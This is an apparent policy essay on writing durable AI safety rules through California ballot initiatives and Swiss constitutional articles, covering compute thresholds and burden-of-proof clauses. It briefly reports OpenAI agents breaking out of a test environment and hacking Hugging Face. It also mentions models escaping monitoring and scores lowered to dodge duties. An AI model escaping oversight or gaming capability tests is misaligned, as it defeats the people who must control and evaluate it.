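| Enforcement of the new duties | Attorney general only | Certain public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm |
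| Later weakening by the legislature | Two-thirds of each chamber, and only to further the purposes | A simple majority of each chamber |

SB 1119 lets a harmed child sue the operator under the law itself, which makes it stronger on enforcement than the initiative. The initiative would have provided stronger supervision, because the attorney general would have received every audit report without having to justify a request.

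The bill became somewhat weaker before it passed. One version required operators to ensure that a companion chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors, and let harmed children seek punitive damages. Neither provision appears in the official summary of the final law, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that amendments made three days before the final vote narrowed the situations in which families could sue.

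The main duties begin on 1 July 2027. The legislature can postpone or repeal them at any time with an ordinary bill, as Colorado's did with its AI act. The campaign got its rules without a popular vote but gave up the protection against weakening. A Swiss committee makes much the same exchange when it withdraws an initiative in return for a statute.

Several other AI initiatives also failed to reach voters. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative to regulate* lists three. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity proposed a state board that could reverse conversions of nonprofit research organisations into companies, including OpenAI's. Alexander Oldham filed the other two. One would have created a commission to review AI companies' plans for serving the public. The other, which was much closer to an AI safety requirement, would have created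 a commission that could license AI companies and refuse them permission to expand their systems' capabilities.

The California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2026) lists 14 propositions for the 3 November election, none of which concerns AI. So nobody knows how Californians would have voted on any of these texts, or how well an AI statute passed by initiative would have held up afterwards.

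### When companies write the protected text

OpenAI's first filing shows that entrenchment does not necessarily favour safety. A company that expects stricter rules can propose mild ones and make them hard to change. Entrenchment protects whatever text voters accept, including its gaps and its limits on enforcement.

In 2020 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart spent $200 million on California's Proposition 22, according to CalMatters. The measure effectively exempted them from a state law that would have required them to give their drivers full employment benefits. Almost 59% of voters approved it. The legislature could amend it only by a seven-eighths vote in each chamber, so six of the 40 senators could block a change. The state supreme court upheld Proposition 22 in 2024.

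The companies did offer drivers some benefits, such as guaranteed minimum pay for time spent on trips, and voters may have thought this was a fair deal. But the companies had far more money than their opponents to make their case, and an AI developer would have the same advantage.

In Switzerland, a company could finance its own initiative for a weak AI article. If it passed, changing it would require a double majority of voters and cantons. Using such an initiative to defeat a stricter one in the same vote would be harder, because the Swiss tie-break decides between an initiative and parliament's counter-proposal. The company would have to persuade parliament to propose the weaker text, which could work very well, judging by the cash vote.

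### How officials carry out winning measures

In *Stealing the Initiative* (2001), Elisabeth Gerber, Arthur Lupia, Mathew McCubbins and Roderick Kiewiet developed a theory of when officials obey a winning initiative and tested it with case studies of measures that Californians had approved. For each measure, they compared what the text required with what legislators, agencies and local authorities then did.

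Under this theory, an official who dislikes an initiative decides whether to comply by weighing the drawbacks of carrying it out against the likely penalty for not doing so. That penalty depends on whether anyone would notice the noncompliance, whether they could prove it and what they could do about it. Most initiatives need several bodies to act, and each makes its own calculation. In the cases studied, officials often carried out only part of a winning measure. They seldom ignored one completely or carried one out in full.

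One example is Proposition 63, which made English California's official language in 1986. It won 73% of the vote and became part of the state constitution. It required the legislature to enforce it and gave residents the right to sue, but the state kept providing services in other languages. Legislators did not want to act, and the wording did not make clear which services had to stop.

Term limits for state legislators, which voters approved in 1990, worked much better, although the legislators they removed had strong reasons to resist. Election officials could easily tell who had served too long, and a rival candidate would have objected if an ineligible name had appeared on the ballot. Proposition 227 of 1998, which required schools to teach mainly in English, fell between the two. Thousands of teachers and administrators had to carry it out, parents could ask for exceptions, and practice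 varied by district.

These cases are old, come from one state, and are a small number chosen for close study, so they can't show how often governments comply with initiatives in general. The explanation still fits the Swiss executive pay case, where the text named the duties and penalties and the government could act alone. It also suggests that the size of the majority matters less than one might hope, since few measures win as clearly as Proposition 63 did.

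An AI testing duty looks more like the schools measure than the term limits. The state would have to appoint or approve testers, companies would have to give them access, and the testers would have to find the dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a test had been thorough. California took a step towards solving this problem in September 2026, again through ordinary statutes. ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids from risks of social* (2026) reports that Newsom signed separate laws requiring rules for independent evaluators and a public register of financially independent AI auditors.

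### Federal law still comes first

Valid federal law overrides even state constitutions, so no state protection works against it. In 1992 Arkansas voters amended their state constitution to keep long-serving members of Congress off the ballot. The US Supreme Court struck down the amendment in 1995 because it conflicted with the federal constitution.

An ordinary federal statute can have the same effect. Arizona voters passed a measure in 2004 requiring people to prove their citizenship when registering to vote. The Voter Protection Act barred the state legislature from repealing it. But in 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that Arizona had to accept the federal registration form without the extra proof, because a 1993 act of Congress required states to accept that form.

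An AI safety article in California's constitution would be open to the same challenge, and the federal campaign against state AI laws makes one likely. Padilla linked that campaign to OpenAI's first initiative, accusing the industry of trying to freeze California's rules after failing to get Congress to displace them. If Congress did pass such a law, it could override a strict AI article without a vote in California, however large the majority that had adopted the article.

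## What do current Swiss initiatives say about AI?

An AI article in the Swiss constitution would not be subject to any higher domestic law, whereas one in California's would be. But no Swiss federal initiative now under way seems to address the gravest dangers of AI, whether by requiring tests for dangerous capabilities, restricting the training of frontier models or dealing with the risk of people losing control of AI systems. The Internet Initiative, which is about to be submitted, covers some AI companies but leaves parliament to define nearly all of their duties.

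### The Internet Initiative, paragraph by paragraph

The entrepreneur Guido Fluri launched the Internet Initiative through his foundation on 3 March 2026. The initiative would add an Article 93a to the constitution, covering communication platforms, search engines, and providers that generate content with automated or AI systems. The full text is in the campaign's signature sheet, Internet-Initiative's *Eidgenössische Volksinitiative «Zum Schutz der Grundrechte und der Demokratie im digitalen Raum»* (2026).

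| Part of Article 93a | Content | What could apply without an implementing law |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | The Confederation legislates to protect fundamental rights and democratic decision-making in the digital space | Nothing |
| Paragraph 2a | The Confederation obliges providers to protect people from violations of their fundamental rights | Nothing |
| Paragraph 2b | It obliges them to prevent the spread of content that contains sexualised violence, or that incites or glorifies violence | Probably nothing, though the duty is fairly precise |
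| Paragraph 2c | It obliges them to limit systemic risks of manipulation of democratic decisions, particularly through disinformation or algorithmic amplification | Nothing |
| Paragraph 2d | It obliges them to protect the population from cybercrime | Nothing |
| Paragraph 3, first sentence | Providers must examine reports of violations free of charge, take the necessary countermeasures and report publicly | Perhaps a little |
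| Paragraph 3, second sentence | The Confederation regulates procedures and supervision | Nothing |

Paragraph 2 requires the Confederation to impose obligations on the providers, so it places no duty on them until parliament acts. In the opening of the French version, Internet-Initiative's *Pour la protection des droits fondamentaux et de la démocratie* (2026), the Confederation likewise "légifère" (legislates).

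Paragraph 3 addresses providers directly, so from the day of the vote a user could argue that a platform must examine a complaint for free. But the complaint must concern a duty under paragraph 2, and until parliament writes those duties, a provider can answer that it has none.

The text also sets no deadline for the law and does not require the Federal Council to act by ordinance in the meantime. Parliament did have a deadline for legislating on tobacco advertising, but missed it.

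News reports make Article 93a sound stricter than it is. Monney (2026), in *Initiative Internet*, writes that the text provides for financial penalties and, as a last resort, restrictions on access to platforms. Le News describes the same sanctions and also mentions a duty to appoint a legal representative in Switzerland. Article 93a contains none of these measures. The backers want them in the implementing law, and parliament could leave them all out without contradicting the text of the constitution.

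The article would cover a company that offers a chatbot or an image generator. Read literally, it would also cover a bank whose software writes account statements, so parliament would have to narrow it. A developer that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally would probably not be covered, because the article concerns communication and content rather than training.

Two of the duties could still support stricter AI rules. Parliament could use the cybercrime duty to require tests of whether a model helps criminals break into computer systems. Paragraph 2a covers fundamental rights, which include the right to life, so parliament could arguably base rules against catastrophic accidents on it. Article 93a would therefore allow quite a few AI safety requirements without guaranteeing any of them.

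### Signatures, supporters and likely opponents

On 4 December 2026 Monney reported that the committee had collected the necessary 100,000 signatures in nine months. It plans to submit them on 16 December, ahead of its 3 September 2027 deadline. Some may be invalid. Tighter checks against forgery have reportedly excluded 10,000 signatures that would previously have counted (Bernet, 2026, *Bundesrat meldet Erfolg gegen «Unterschriften-Bschiss»*).

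If the committee submits on that date, parliament has until June 2029 to make its recommendation, and the vote could come as late as April 2030. A counter-proposal could add another year.

The 18 committee members include politicians from the Swiss People's Party on the right, the Greens and Social Democrats on the left, and several parties in between. The Social Democratic Party distributed its own signature sheets (SP Schweiz, 2026). Several well-known people from French-speaking Switzerland have joined the campaign, including the Olympic freestyle skiing champion Mathilde Gremaud. This broad alliance could help in the cantons that usually defeat left-wing initiatives, although the politicians' parties may not all recommend a yes vote.

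Neither Monney nor Le News names any organised opponents, but the debate about a related bill suggests the likely objections. In October 2025 the Federal Council presented a draft law on communication platforms and search engines. The initiative committee considers the draft too weak and says the government watered it down because of pressure from technology companies and fear of American retaliation during a customs dispute.

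The Swiss Pirate Party warns of the opposite danger, that strict liability could push companies to remove lawful content as a precaution (Piratenpartei, 2026). In its response to the draft law, the party argues that platforms should not be liable for what users post, at least until someone reports it. The same objection applies to paragraph 2b of the initiative, which would require providers to prevent the spread of certain content, not just remove it after a complaint.

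Businesses may object too. In a position paper on digital sovereignty, economiesuisse (2026) prefers technical expertise, open standards and global cooperation to digital isolation. That argument would fit a campaign against blocking foreign services, although it is not about the initiative.

Parliament could also use the draft law as a counter-offer by tightening it, adding generative AI and asking the committee to withdraw its initiative. If ten of the 18 committee members agreed, users' protection would come from a statute instead of the constitution.

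### Digital security and the electronic identity

The initiative "For the digital security of Switzerland" would add Article 57a to the constitution. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss people's initiative calls for digital security*, the article would require the Confederation to ensure effective security rules for all public and private players in the digital space, guarantee that the rules are implemented, and better protect personal data. The association Swiss Digital Pact, which describes itself as independent of political parties, has until 2 December 2027 to collect signatures. Swiss IT Magazine's *Neue Initiative fordert mehr digitale Sicherheit für die Schweiz* (2026) adds that the campaign also wants to teach people about security and data.

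This is an instruction to legislate, so its effect would depend on parliament. Again, a statute proposed by the government may come first. In September 2026 the Federal Council ordered a cybersecurity bill by June 2027 (Conseil fédéral, 2026). The bill is meant to set binding requirements for makers, importers and sellers of software and hardware, and to ban the distribution of unsafe products. AI models are software, so the bill could lead to some AI safety requirements if its definition of "unsafe" went beyond ordinary security flaws.

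The third initiative instead aims to keep the state electronic identity (e-ID) voluntary. Before voters narrowly accepted the e-ID in September 2025, the Federal Council promised that using it would be voluntary. The official voting booklet explained that making it compulsory would require a change in the law. Inside IT's *Volksinitiative will Freiwilligkeit der E-ID absichern* (2026) reports that the initiative's committee wants the promise in the constitution. One of the initiative's leaders trusts the government but wants the promise kept for decades to come, according to La Télé's *Les opposants à l’e-ID lancent une initiative pour encadrer le numérique* (2026).

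Of the three initiatives, this one would leave parliament the least to decide. It would prohibit anyone from making access to goods and services depend solely on an e-ID, or putting people without one at a disadvantage. Federal and cantonal digital wallets could manage proofs of identity, but authorities could not use them for payments or to monitor people's behaviour. A court could probably apply the ban on payments without an implementing law. "Disadvantage" is vaguer, because it is unclear whether the word would cover a shop's discount for customers who identify themselves electronically.

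The 2025 vote also shows that a rule's legal level can decide whether it passes. The e-ID act won 50.39% of the vote but only eight cantons. This was enough for a statute, but a constitutional amendment, which also needs a majority of cantons, would have clearly failed. The cantonal majority is usually an obstacle for initiatives, but this committee might now find it easier to win than the popular majority if the cantons that rejected the e-ID also support limits on it.

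The initiative has until 17 May 2028 to collect its signatures. Two of the movements involved, Freunde der Verfassung and Aufrecht Schweiz, were also among the groups behind an initiative to rank the constitution above international law. That initiative failed in April 2025 because it did not get enough signatures, according to March-Anzeiger's *Initiative zur Stärkung der Schweizer Rechte kommt nicht zustande* (2025).

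If the government promised to use only independently tested models in hospitals or power grids, for example, an AI safety campaign could use the same method to turn that promise into a constitutional duty. So far, the government has made few promises about dangerous AI that a campaign could use.

### The article parliament wants

Parliament has also asked for a constitutional article on digitalisation. The Council of States adopted a motion for one in March 2026, and the National Council then approved it by 125 votes to 65, according to Netzwoche's *Auch Nationalrat gibt grünes Licht für Digitalisierungsartikel in der Verfassung* (2026). The justice ministry is preparing a public consultation.

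The article has little to do with AI safety, despite its name. Its supporters mainly want the Confederation, cantons and communes to use compatible systems. digitalswitzerland (2025) and other industry groups backed an earlier motion with the same title because national standards would make it easier for authorities to exchange data. Their example was a shared standard that lets people report a change of address online.

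That earlier motion, by Benedikt Würth of the Council of States, included a draft text. The text would have required the Confederation to get the consent of a joint federal and cantonal body when using its new legislative power. The Federal Council opposed the motion partly because of this text. The later motion contained no draft text, and the Federal Council accepted it.

Government lawyers will write the first draft of parliament's article, and both chambers can edit it. The final article will probably give the state new powers to coordinate its own work, whereas an AI safety article would have to impose duties on companies.

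### What a citizens' assembly asked for

The public may be concerned about dangerous AI even though no initiative addresses it. In 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, worked with the University of Geneva to survey people in French-speaking Switzerland and hold a citizens' assembly. The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random, and 734 people answered.

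The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In addition, 81% were worried about malicious uses such as hacking, and 70% wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly. Only 10% had high trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for Swiss authorities.

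However, when respondents could name at most two goals for Swiss AI policy, about 68% chose privacy and data protection. Roughly 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, calculated from its 21.3% share of all answers. Many people would sympathise with a campaign on loss of control, but it would have to compete with concerns that are easier to picture.

The organisers selected 40 citizens by a weighted random draw from the 177 respondents who volunteered. Over four days in November 2025, they heard from experts and politicians and agreed on 20 proposals. The citizens asked for a federal office for AI, legislation that includes an independent body to audit compliance with ethical standards, and a task force against cybercrime. They also proposed a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

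None of the 20 proposals would ban a type of model or require tests for dangerous capabilities. The closest statement is in the preamble, where the participants call for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously. That could support a strict article, but the participants did not propose one.

The results are a weak guide to a national vote. Only about one in ten people answered the survey, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The survey also left out German-speaking Switzerland, including Aargau, St. Gallen and Lucerne, which could decide whether an AI article wins a majority of cantons. Assembly participants came away with a more favourable view of AI on average, so better information would not necessarily increase support for a ban.

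National Council members from all parliamentary groups want global AI risks to be central to the Geneva summit, according to Schurter (2026) in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*.

### Whom could a Swiss article bind?

Swiss authorities can most easily control what happens in Switzerland, so a constitutional article could ban dangerous AI training there, regardless of who owns the computers. The ban would apply to foreign companies and to Swiss universities, including the researchers at EPFL and ETH Zurich who built the open language model Apertus. An American company could respond by moving the work abroad. The article would also have to specify whether an engineer in Zurich who directs a training run in Texas is "training a model in Switzerland".

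Another option is to bind companies according to where they are based. A new responsible business initiative, launched after an earlier one failed to win a majority of the cantons in 2020, does this. Schweizerische Bundeskanzlei's *Eidgenössische Volksinitiative «Für verantwortungsvolle Grossunternehmen»* (2025) covers large companies that have their registered office, central administration or principal place of business in Switzerland. That works for a commodity trader in Geneva, but an AI article with the same wording would miss a developer in San Francisco even if half the Swiss population used its chatbot. The developer's Swiss subsidiary might be too small to count.

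To apply to companies based abroad, the article would have to cover services offered to people in Switzerland. The Internet Initiative leaves room for this because it refers to providers without saying where they must be based. Enforcement would be harder. A Swiss representative would give the authorities somewhere to send an order or a fine, and blocking a company's website would put pressure on it if it ignored them. But blocking would not stop people from using a model they had already downloaded.

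The state can also set conditions as a customer. An article could bar public bodies from buying AI systems that have not passed outside tests. A foreign company could ignore the rule and lose only its Swiss public contracts, so the effect on the largest developers would probably be small. But the rule could protect hospitals, courts and power grids from untested systems, and the government could enforce it without foreign cooperation.

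Some of the administration's internal arrangements for AI are in ordinances, which the Federal Council can change alone. For example, its draft amendment *Ordonnance sur les services numériques et la transformation numérique dans l’administration fédérale* provides for a network linking the offices that deal with AI. A constitutional purchasing rule would be much harder to loosen than an ordinance.

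### How treaties could limit enforcement

An AI article that conflicted with a trade agreement would still be valid, but Switzerland could run into trouble when enforcing it.

Switzerland belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under the WTO's rules on services, a member that has opened a market may not discriminate against foreign suppliers in it, and a complete ban can count as an unlawful limit on market access. The rules allow exceptions for measures needed to protect public order or human life, among other things. In 2005, the WTO's appeals body accepted that American restrictions on online gambling could in principle be necessary to protect public morals. The United States still lost the dispute because it could not show that it treated domestic and foreign companies alike in betting on horse races.

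A Swiss testing duty would therefore be easier to defend if it applied equally to Apertus and to an American model. Similarly, the WTO's procurement agreement, which Switzerland has joined, would let authorities demand tests but not use them as a pretext for favouring Swiss suppliers. Only governments can bring WTO complaints, and disputes take years, so a developer that objected to the tests would probably do better to ask its government to threaten tariffs. The Internet Initiative's committee believes that fear of American retaliation weakened the platform bill before any treaty dispute began.

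The agreement with the EU on product tests could be a more immediate problem for AI built into machines. Switzerland usually solves such problems by following EU law. The planned cybersecurity act is to build on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and Fluri told Monney that the Internet Initiative aims to bring Switzerland into line with existing European rules. This reduces the risk of a trade conflict, but it makes Swiss rules vulnerable to changes in EU law. When the EU postpones a duty, as it did with high-risk AI, Swiss companies can argue that keeping the stricter rule puts them at a disadvantage.

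### Giving the government orders for its foreign policy

A Swiss article could also have effects abroad by specifying what the Federal Council must do in international negotiations. The initiative to join the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons is a useful model. An alliance including GSoA, a Swiss anti-militarist group, submitted it on 23 December 2025 with more than 130,000 signatures.

According to GSoA's *Einreichung der Volksinitiative für den Beitritt der Schweiz zum UNO-Atomwaffenverbotsvertrag* (2025), Switzerland helped negotiate the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons and voted for it in 2017. Both chambers of parliament asked the Federal Council in 2018 to sign and ratify it. The Federal Council refused, and confirmed its refusal in March 2024. It could also refuse to act on a parliamentary motion for an AI treaty, such as the one it opposed in November, even if both chambers adopted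 it.

The nuclear initiative is hard to misinterpret. Its first sentence says that Switzerland joins the treaty. The second requires the Federal Council to ratify it and send the ratification document to the UN. Anyone could check whether the government had done so. But the text sets no deadline and does not expressly forbid a later withdrawal.

The initiative may also be easier to win than one that regulates companies. In a November 2025 poll that GSoA cites, 72% of voters supported joining the treaty and 17% opposed it. Even among Swiss People's Party supporters, 51% were in favour. Switzerland has no nuclear weapons, so joining would require little sacrifice from voters. An agreement to limit dangerous AI could have a similar appeal if most of the affected developers were abroad.

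Switzerland cannot join a treaty banning dangerous AI because none exists. A constitutional article could require the government to propose one, and perhaps to ratify any treaty that met certain conditions. But it could not make other countries agree, and a government that disliked the task could make a token effort and report that the talks had failed.

The Europe Initiative concerns relations with the EU. Its text, published by the Federal Chancellery, would require the Federal Council to conclude the necessary treaties "without delay" and submit them to parliament within 12 months of the end of negotiations. This deadline depends on the EU as well as Switzerland, because the 12 months would start only once both sides had finished negotiating. A constitutional article on AI would need duties that the government could fulfil alone, such as presenting a draft treaty by a fixed date and publishing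 a yearly record of its votes in international bodies.

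## How could an AI safety article be written to last?

A constitutional order to the government, such as one to ratify a treaty, is easy to word exactly. A duty on AI developers is harder to word because it depends on which models count as dangerous and what a test must show. If the article leaves these questions open, parliament can make the duty as weak as it likes, as it did with immigration quotas. The article could instead set a number, but that number may be wrong by the day of the vote, and correcting it would take another double majority.

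Drafters have to choose what a later majority should be unable to change, and they need a reason for binding that majority.

### Why bind a later majority?

The classic argument relies on precommitment, which means limiting your own future choices because you expect to choose badly. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster used the example of Ulysses, who told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Voters might similarly expect parliament to give way when an AI company threatens to leave the country or a foreign rival releases a stronger model, and they could rule out certain concessions in advance.

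Elster later doubted this comparison, pointing out in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others rather than themselves. This is true of an AI safety committee, which mainly wants to bind parliament. But voters who restrict parliament are instructing their own representatives, which is easier to justify than instructing strangers. The cantonal majority requirement is harder to defend, because it can stop most voters from repealing a restriction they no longer want.

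The law professors Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs argue in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015) that formal rules against repeal are only one way to make a policy last. A pension scheme, for example, creates recipients who will vote against anyone who cuts it, so it can be as hard to remove as a constitutional article. They question why lawyers distrust formal entrenchment so much more than political entrenchment.

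Their argument implies that having no AI rule also constrains later parliaments. Once hospitals and banks have built their work around a model, a later parliament will struggle to withdraw it, even though no law protects it. The argument also implies that an AI article would be harder to weaken if some people had a stake in keeping it, such as professional testers or developers that had already paid to comply and didn't want cheaper rivals to escape the duty. An industry can entrench weak rules in the same way.

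Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that precommitment conflicts with democratic equality. Unlike Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens would cloud his judgment, later voters who want to loosen an AI rule may be thinking as clearly as the voters who adopted it and may simply disagree with them. Giving the earlier voters the final word therefore treats the two groups unequally. Thomas Jefferson made a related argument in a 1789 letter to James Madison, writing that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution should expire after 19 years.

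This objection is strong against most regulation but weaker when the rule prevents harm that nobody can undo. A majority that allows the release of a catastrophically dangerous model also binds later majorities, because no vote can reverse the result. That would justify entrenching a short article about mass death or loss of human control, but not one about labels on chatbots.

The more practical problem is that knowledge changes. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's frontier AI law SB 53, describes a dilemma in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act early or leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. The law's first year in force supports the point. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that after OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked the company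 Hugging Face, California decided that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

By November 2026, California's government wanted much more. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends independent testing throughout a model's development, a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

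A constitutional article would not have prevented these additions if it set only a minimum and left parliament free to demand more. But it would cause trouble if experts found that one of its duties was useless or harmful. A ban on training models with certain hacking skills, for example, might also stop researchers from building defences against hackers.

### Do hard-to-amend constitutions change less?

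In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton compared constitutions from around the world and found that the formal difficulty of amendment explained little about how often countries amended them. A country's amendment rate under its previous constitution was a better predictor. They treat that rate as a sign of "amendment culture", a country's shared attitude towards changing its constitution.

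Australia has a double majority rule similar to Switzerland's. An Australian amendment needs a majority of voters nationwide and a majority in at least four of the six states. Australians have approved only 8 of the 45 amendments put to them since 1901, and none since 1977. The Swiss have approved dozens since then. Australian citizens can't propose amendments, but this explains only part of the gap, because most successful Swiss amendments have also come from parliament.

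Other researchers think formal rules matter more. George Tsebelis argues in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2022) that strict procedures make significant amendments rare, while easy procedures allow amendments without causing them. The disagreement is partly about how to measure strictness, since a two-thirds vote in one country is hard to compare with a referendum in another.

In an earlier study, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that whole constitutions tended to last longer if they were more detailed and easier to amend. One plausible reason is that people who can adjust a text have less need to replace it. Detail and flexibility may therefore work well together, although drafters often treat them as opposites.

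These studies cover constitutions as a whole, so they can't predict whether a single Swiss article on AI would survive. They suggest that a campaign should not rely too heavily on the double majority. Swiss voters often amend their constitution, so a proposal to repeal the AI article would not seem strange to them. That weakens the protection, but it also partly answers the democratic objection, since voters can correct a mistake.

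### What a 10^26 threshold would miss

Many AI laws identify powerful models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This measure is practical because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because for years the models with the most training compute were usually the most capable.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, ten times as many, according to the National Law Review. When California adopted that threshold, lawyers worried that it would cover too much. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that cheaper computing and heavy investment could push more models over it.

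The opposite problem appeared within about a year. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers get the same capability from fewer operations.

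The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied that he thought Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had probably used more than 10^26 operations, but that several versions of Opus had used less.

Suppose the Swiss constitution required outside testing for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models of 2026 could reach Swiss users without outside testing. If Nesov is right, the article would still cover the strongest ones. It would also cover a badly designed model that used a huge amount of computing but achieved little. The article would have lost much of its effect without parliament weakening it.

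The slow initiative procedure makes this worse. As an illustration, assume that developers need only a third as much computing each year to reach a given capability. Up to 58 months can pass between the first signature and the vote, even without the extra year for a counter-proposal. A capability that took 10^26 operations when the campaign began would then take

10^26 ÷ 3^(58/12) ≈ 5 × 10^23

operations on the day of the vote, about one two-hundredth of the original number. Starting with 10^25 instead would buy the drafters only about two years.

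Drafters could choose a much lower threshold, but it would then cover models that nobody considers dangerous. For example, training Apertus, a Swiss university project, took several times 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb, so a threshold of 5 × 10^23 would have covered it from the start.

A different measurement would not remove the problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers base shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. A limit on loss alone would not have distinguished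 between them. It might also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers a possible safety risk in itself.

Kaplan would instead combine tests of what a finished model can do, how well it can escape monitoring, and how much of AI development is done by AI itself. Outside evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work. This seems a better basis for a safety rule, but such a set of tests couldn't be expected to stay current if it were written into a constitution.

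Anthropic (2026) had already suggested in June that a threshold based on capabilities might become necessary as dangerous models became cheaper to train. For now, it proposed covering developers that use more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic would itself be subject to this law. The financial test would exempt a small company even if its model was dangerous, and such companies matter more as training gets cheaper.

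Ordinary statutes can deal with a number that goes out of date by requiring someone to review it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The criteria in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* would also suit a Swiss article: developers should be able to tell before training whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the answer.

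The department can only send its recommendations to the legislature, which can ignore them. Under SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, according to the summary in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. A Swiss constitutional article could give an expert body the same power, and parliament could not take it away without a double majority. The body could then update the number in the definition without changing the duty.

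### Proof before use

Several current or recent Swiss initiatives contain clauses that an AI committee could borrow. For example, *Für den Schutz vor schädlicher Strahlung! (Millimeterwellen-Initiative)* (2025) would allow telecoms companies to use millimetre-wave frequencies for mobile phone networks only after somebody has proved that these frequencies have no harmful or annoying effects on people or the environment.

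This clause reverses the usual burden of proof, which requires an authority to show that a technology is dangerous before restricting it. Under the clause, uncertainty keeps the technology off the market, so the companies that want to sell it have a reason to pay for research. For AI, the clause could prevent a model's release until an independent tester had examined it.

But the wording has two weaknesses that an AI committee should avoid. It doesn't name anyone to judge the proof, so a government that favoured the technology could accept a weak study. It also requires proof of no harmful effects, which science can hardly ever provide. No useful AI model would pass such a test, because even a good one will sometimes give harmful advice. A workable standard would name a few severe harms and test whether the model substantially increases their likelihood.

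Like the Internet Initiative, the clause addresses the Confederation, so a court might find that no ban existed until the authorities issued one. The wording "No one may offer such a model until..." would be much more likely to apply from the start.

### Ceilings and triggers

A committee based at the office of the Young Liberals, the youth wing of the liberal FDP, wants to slow the growth of the federal administration. The Verwaltungsbremse-Initiative's *Für ein faires Gleichgewicht zwischen Bundesverwaltung und Bevölkerung (Verwaltungsbremse)* (2026) would stop federal personnel spending from rising by a higher percentage than the Swiss median wage. Because the constitution would contain this formula, the permitted amount would change with wages without a constitutional amendment.

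The committee also anticipated that the government might get round the ceiling by outsourcing administrative work, so money paid to outside organisations for that work would count as spending on personnel. An AI article with a compute limit would need a similar clause to stop developers from splitting one large training run into several smaller ones and counting each separately.

It is hard to find a suitable index for AI. The median wage is an official statistic that few people have a reason to manipulate. AI developers measure loss on different sets of text, and Radar Digital notes that even the scores on Anthropic's capability index came from tests with different settings. A company could also try to lower its model's score if a lower score meant fewer duties. Some initiatives use a scientific standard instead. The text of the environmental responsibility initiative, which the Bundesrat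 (the Federal Council) reproduced for parliament, would have given the country ten years to bring the environmental damage from its consumption within "planetary boundaries", limits that scientists have proposed for the climate, biodiversity and other systems. Voters rejected the initiative in February 2025. AI research doesn't yet have a comparable set of limits.

The initiative against a Switzerland of ten million people relied on fixed numbers. Under the text in the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesbeschluss zur Volksinitiative «Keine 10-Millionen-Schweiz! (Nachhaltigkeitsinitiative)»* (2026), the permanent population could not exceed ten million before 2050. The article defined who counted and set out what would happen as the number rose:

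| Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|
| More than 9.5 million before 2050 | The government and parliament take measures, particularly on asylum and family reunification. People with provisional admission can no longer get residence permits or citizenship. The government tries to renegotiate treaties that increase the population. |
| More than 10 million | The authorities use every measure available to them and end such treaties as soon as possible. |
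| Still above the limit two years later, with no exemption that solves the problem | Switzerland ends its agreement with the EU on free movement. |

Some of these consequences would have left parliament little to interpret. "Take measures" is vague, but the ban on residence permits would have applied as soon as the population passed 9.5 million. easyvote's *10-Millionen-Schweiz* (2026) put the population at about 9.1 million at the end of 2025 and cited a federal estimate that it would pass 9.5 million in 2031, so the authorities would have had years of notice.

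An AI article could likewise prescribe consequences for a particular event. For example, if a model escaped its developer's control and attacked outside computers, the developer might have to withdraw it until testers had found the cause. But while the state counts residents itself, AI companies usually learn of such incidents first. A company would be reluctant to report one if doing so automatically took its product off the market, so the article would also need inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

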